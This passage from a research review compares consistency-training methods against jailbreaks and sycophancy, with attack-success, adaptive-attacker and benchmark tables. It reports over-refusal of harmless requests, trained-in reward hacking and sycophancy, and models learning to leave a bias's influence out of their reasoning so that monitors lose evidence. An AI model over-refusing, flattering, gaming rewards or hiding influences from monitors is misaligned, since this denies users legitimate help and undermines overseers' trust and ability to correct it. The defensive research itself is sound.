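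The researchers compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the disguised one. The other was supervised training on what they call stale data, meaning answers from the previous generation of models. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm is a set of unambiguously harmful requests, to which the researchers applied jailbreaks, and the WildGuardTest prompts are jailbreak attempts.

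| Training | ClearHarm answered | WildGuardTest answered | Harmless XSTest answered | Disguised harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Averaged over the two harmful sets, the attack success rate fell from 57.5% before training to 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. The share of harmless prompts answered, averaged over the two harmless sets, also fell, from 93.8% before training to 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT.

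BCT's main drawback was that the model refused 26.9% of disguised harmless requests, up from 1.9% before the training. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model only on disguised harmful requests, which were also the only kind in BCT's training set here. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless examples would fix the problem, but did not try it because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They also note that with some other BCT settings, the model's safety improved less but it refused fewer harmless prompts. The harmless sets were small, with 86 XSTest prompts and 105 disguised ones, so the differences on XSTest are uncertain.

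ACT was less effective against attacks but caused much less refusal of disguised harmless requests. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut attack success on ClearHarm only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while the model answered every disguised harmless prompt. This may be because of how the two methods define their losses. A model can satisfy BCT by refusing everything when all the targets are refusals. ACT's targets are hidden states, so a model that refused everything would still have a high loss if its hidden states differed from the original ones.

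A developer who trains on the model's own answers can generate new targets when the refusal policy changes, instead of rewriting an old dataset. But using the model's own answers did not clearly give better refusals. On Gemini, training on stale data let an average of 12.6% of attacks succeed, more than with BCT, but the model also answered more harmless prompts (85.1%). On Gemma 3 4B, stale data cut attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. Much of BCT's benefit in these experiments could therefore be the familiar effect of training on reworded harmful requests paired with refusals.

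In a later study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce BCT's benefit. Across the five open models they trained, average attack success with BCT rose from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm and from 23% to 25% on WildJailbreak, and stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench. They used only 65 to 175 training requests per model, with up to four wrappers for each, and trained only small add-on sets of weights.

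Matching the model's attention patterns, a method they introduced, did better on average and cut attack success on ClearHarm to 27%. But it raised attack success on the safest of the five models from 6% to 27%.

### Consistent answers, inconsistent activations

Irpan and colleagues also tracked both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT increased the distance between the model's hidden states for the two prompts. ACT reduced that distance but barely reduced BCT's loss. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, so the model could learn to give the same answer to both prompts while its representations of them moved further apart.

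In the toy model, BCT could raise the harm number for the play scene, or make the model respond more strongly to that number, without constraining the number for form. In Wang and colleagues' AIR experiment, by contrast, hidden states moved closer together as the model became more consistent. So the distance between hidden states is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to ignore wording.

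Gautam and colleagues repeated the measurement with two more internal targets, attention patterns and the states inside the feed-forward blocks. Training on any of the three internal targets reduced the losses for the other two, while training with BCT mostly reduced only BCT's own loss. At one middle layer, the three internal methods also changed the hidden states in similar directions. Their average changes had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another and close to zero with BCT's average change.

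These measurements all come from sycophancy, but another of their experiments concerns refusal. They put harmful requests in several jailbreak wrappers and measured how much each wrapper changed the hidden states of three models. The changes were large, and about the same size whether the model complied or refused. Most of the change a wrapper causes may therefore be irrelevant to the decision, as in the toy example, where form accounted for 9 of the 9.64 units of distance. ACT penalizes all of the change. Adding ACT to BCT on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless prompts answered.

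### Fresh answers against adaptive attacks

Han and colleagues tested OPCT on three open models, training each on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions and testing it on 100 others. Both BCT and OPCT nearly eliminated successful attacks from a fixed set of jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 32% to 0% with either method on Qwen3 4B, from 38% to 4% with BCT and 0% with OPCT on Qwen3 8B, and from 36% to 0% with BCT and 1% with OPCT on gpt-oss-20b.

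They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. For every harmful request, the attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts, and it could revise each attempt based on the previous reply. A request counted as broken if the attacker succeeded in any session. The attackers broke about 97% of requests on the untrained models.

The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT in this test. According to the abstract, BCT defended against 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, the attacker broke 87% of requests. The results section and its chart are more reliable. There, attacks on BCT succeed about 12% of the time on Qwen3 4B, 4% on Qwen3 8B and 5% on average, compared with 0% and 1% for OPCT on the two Qwen models. An appendix table gives higher figures for BCT: 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% on the three models. Attack success against OPCT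 is at or near zero in every version, so its advantage on the Qwen models seems real, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

The methods differed more in how much they damaged the models' other abilities. The table shows accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and in following explicit instructions about the form of an answer (IFEval).

| Model | Training | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
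|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

BCT's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b is worth little, because the model lost most of its other abilities. OPCT did far less damage to that model, but Qwen3 8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics under OPCT, which is more than "minimal" damage.

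The training settings may explain much of the collapse under BCT. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for OPCT and trained on the same 100 examples five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues trained on each of their examples once. Afterward, Gemma 3 4B scored the same as before on a broad knowledge test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90.3% to 85.4%.

The study also leaves open whether the training makes models refuse harmless requests. All 100 training requests were harmful, so a model could have learned to refuse anything that looked like a role-play scene. Han and colleagues say BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse too much, but they report no refusal rates for harmless requests after jailbreak training with either method.

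### Recovering from a bad start

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a related method and gives a theoretical reason to train on fresh answers. It proves that training on fixed answers can leave undetermined how likely a model is to refuse once it has written an agreeable opening. Two models can have the same training loss and almost the same refusal rate when they answer from the beginning, yet one always goes on to refuse after a given agreeable opening and the other never does.

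Training the model to match the frozen copy on fresh answers limits how much less often it can recover than the copy does. If *D* is the KL divergence between what the two models would write after that opening, their probabilities of refusing can differ by at most √(*D*/2). When *D* = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points, so if the copy would recover 95% of the time, the model in training must recover at least 85% of the time. If the copy would recover only 30% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is 20%, so the bound is useful only when the copy itself recovers often.

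Their method generates new attacks on the current model in every round and trains on the answers that a judge rates harmful. To limit over-refusal, it also trains the model to match the frozen copy on ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers attacked each model in five ways and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. The share of broken requests fell from 100% to 14% on Qwen2.5 14B and from 100% to 8% on Llama 3 8B. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered also fell, from 84% to 31% on Qwen and from 80% to 44% on Llama.

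Models refused even more harmless requests when the training left out harmless prompts. After a single round, a Llama model trained without them answered none of the XSTest prompts, while one trained with them answered 75.6%. The training made Qwen's refusals more robust to attacks but also more dependent on vocabulary. Its harmless training prompts were all ordinary conversation, with few innocent uses of alarming words, and its refusal rate on prompts that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense rose from 8% to 68%.

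*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also supports using fresh answers, though in a different setting. In that study, a small model with safety built into its pretraining taught another model. Training the learner on its own answers worked better than training it on the teacher's. Training on the teacher's answers sometimes gave weaker safety than ordinary safety training.

### When the plain answer is wrong

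Consistency training extends a model's mistakes to reworded requests, just as it extends its good decisions. A model that wrongly refuses to say where to buy a can of coke would learn to refuse the same request when it is written in French or as part of a play.

Irpan and colleagues dealt with this by discarding harmful requests that the model answered in plain form. Later methods try to improve the target instead:

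- *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the frozen copy a written safety policy, and the model in training learns to behave as if it had the policy too.
- *EOPSA* (2026) gives the copy one of two hints, either that the request is harmful and it must refuse, or that the request is harmless and it must answer without disclaimers.
- For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues told the copy that each request was harmful.

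The last two methods require knowing beforehand which requests are harmful, so they lose part of the original appeal of consistency training, which was that it avoided labelling.

Even the wording of the frozen copy's prompt can make the copy a poor training target. In one experiment with requests from WildJailbreak, *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) found that a Gemma 3 teacher refused 32% of the harmless ones, while the model learning from it refused 10%. Matching the teacher would have increased over-refusal. With a different prompt template, the teacher refused 12% and the learner 19.5%, so matching would have reduced over-refusal.

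### Making bad behaviour consistent

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how BCT and ACT changed the rate of each behaviour, in percentage points averaged over 20 runs.

| Trained-in behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
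| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a shortcut in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of its 20 runs. BCT also increased it on average, but that could be chance, since sycophancy fell in about a third of its runs. Neither method had a reliable effect on the shortcut.

Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods *reduce* sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Google DeepMind's models usually answered plain questions well, and training extended those good answers to questions with a cue. The deliberately sycophantic models often flattered the user even without a cue, so training made flattery more common.

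This cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward-hacking models also started out bad and improved a great deal. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between situations and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. They found that the training answers from a smaller and a larger model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

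A model that answers harmful requests only when they are disguised in certain ways fits the unstable pattern, which is encouraging for refusal. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. In Llama models, it averaged 19.8 points for base models and was close to zero for instruction-tuned models, which are the usual starting point for refusal training.

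Refusal got slightly worse, however. On StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much a response helps with a harmful request, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. None of this training was about harmful requests, so a developer who uses consistency training for another purpose needs to check refusal afterwards.

Gautam and colleagues found a larger side effect when they used BCT to teach Gemma 3 27B to keep answering calmly after a user repeatedly rejected its work. The training succeeded, but it also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure, even when the pressure came from someone who wanted harmful help.

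### Context that the answer needs

A wrapper may also contain instructions that the model should follow. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. Han and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B look like an example. After BCT, the model was almost as good at science and mathematics as before, but its score for following instructions about an answer's form fell by 39 points. After OPCT, that score fell by 16 points. General damage to the model would probably have lowered the science and mathematics scores too.

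Adding harmless pairs to the training data, the obvious way to fix over-refusal, makes this problem worse if the method trains the model to copy whole answers. Suppose a user asks for a play scene in which a clerk reads out an honest message to a boss. The model's answer to the plain request is just the message, so BCT would train it to leave out the play. If the wrapped request were in French and the plain one in English, BCT would train the model to answer in English. This hardly matters for a harmful request, because a refusal doesn't need a scene. For a harmless one, the model should still decide to help, as it does with the plain request, but almost everything else in its answer should change. WIFA has the same difficulty, because it pairs wrapped harmless requests with the answers to their plain versions.

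### Matching only the decision

Training a model to copy whole answers can also hide what influenced it. BCT trains a model to answer a biased question as it answers the plain one. The target answer never mentions the bias, because the plain question contains none. Training therefore discourages the model from mentioning the bias in its written reasoning, even when the bias still sways it. Developers who monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation would lose evidence.

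Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, measured how often a model's response mentioned a hint that had switched its answer to the wrong option. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) substantially reduced this rate in both models they tested, including for kinds of hint absent from training. A control model trained only on unbiased questions mentioned hints about as often as before.

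Their alternative, rate matching consistency training, leaves the wording of the answer alone and compares only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. They tested it on sycophancy, but the same formula works for refusal. The model answers each prompt many times. If it refuses the plain prompt at rate *p* and the wrapped one at rate *p*′, each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

−(*p*′ − *p*)(*T* − *p*′),

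where *T* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. For the forged note, *p* is 0.98 and *p*′ is 0.2, so a refusal earns 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62 and an answer earns −0.78 × 0.2 = −0.16. Reinforcement learning then makes refusals more common until the two rates match and the rewards reach zero.

The same rule corrects over-refusal. If the model refuses the plain request for an honest message 2% of the time but refuses it 50% of the time when the request is set in a play, a refusal gets a reward of −0.24 and an answer gets 0.24. The model can still write the message as a scene, or in French, because the reward does not depend on style.

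Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of misleading hint and tested them on that and five others. On the five new kinds, rate matching reduced sycophancy in Llama as much as BCT did, and it also reduced sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b, where BCT made no significant difference on average. Neither model became significantly less likely to mention the new hints, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind it was trained on less often. Rewarding only the final decision therefore removes most of the pressure to hide an influence, but some can remain if nearly all answers with the desired decision don't mention the influence.

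Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all. For refusal, a developer would also need a classifier that reliably recognises refusals, including partial ones. The basic reward doesn't hold the plain prompt's refusal rate in place, so changes meant for the play scene could also make the model less likely to refuse the plain request. Imran and colleagues describe an extra reward that ties the plain rate to its starting value, but they did not need it for sycophancy and have not tested the method on refusal.
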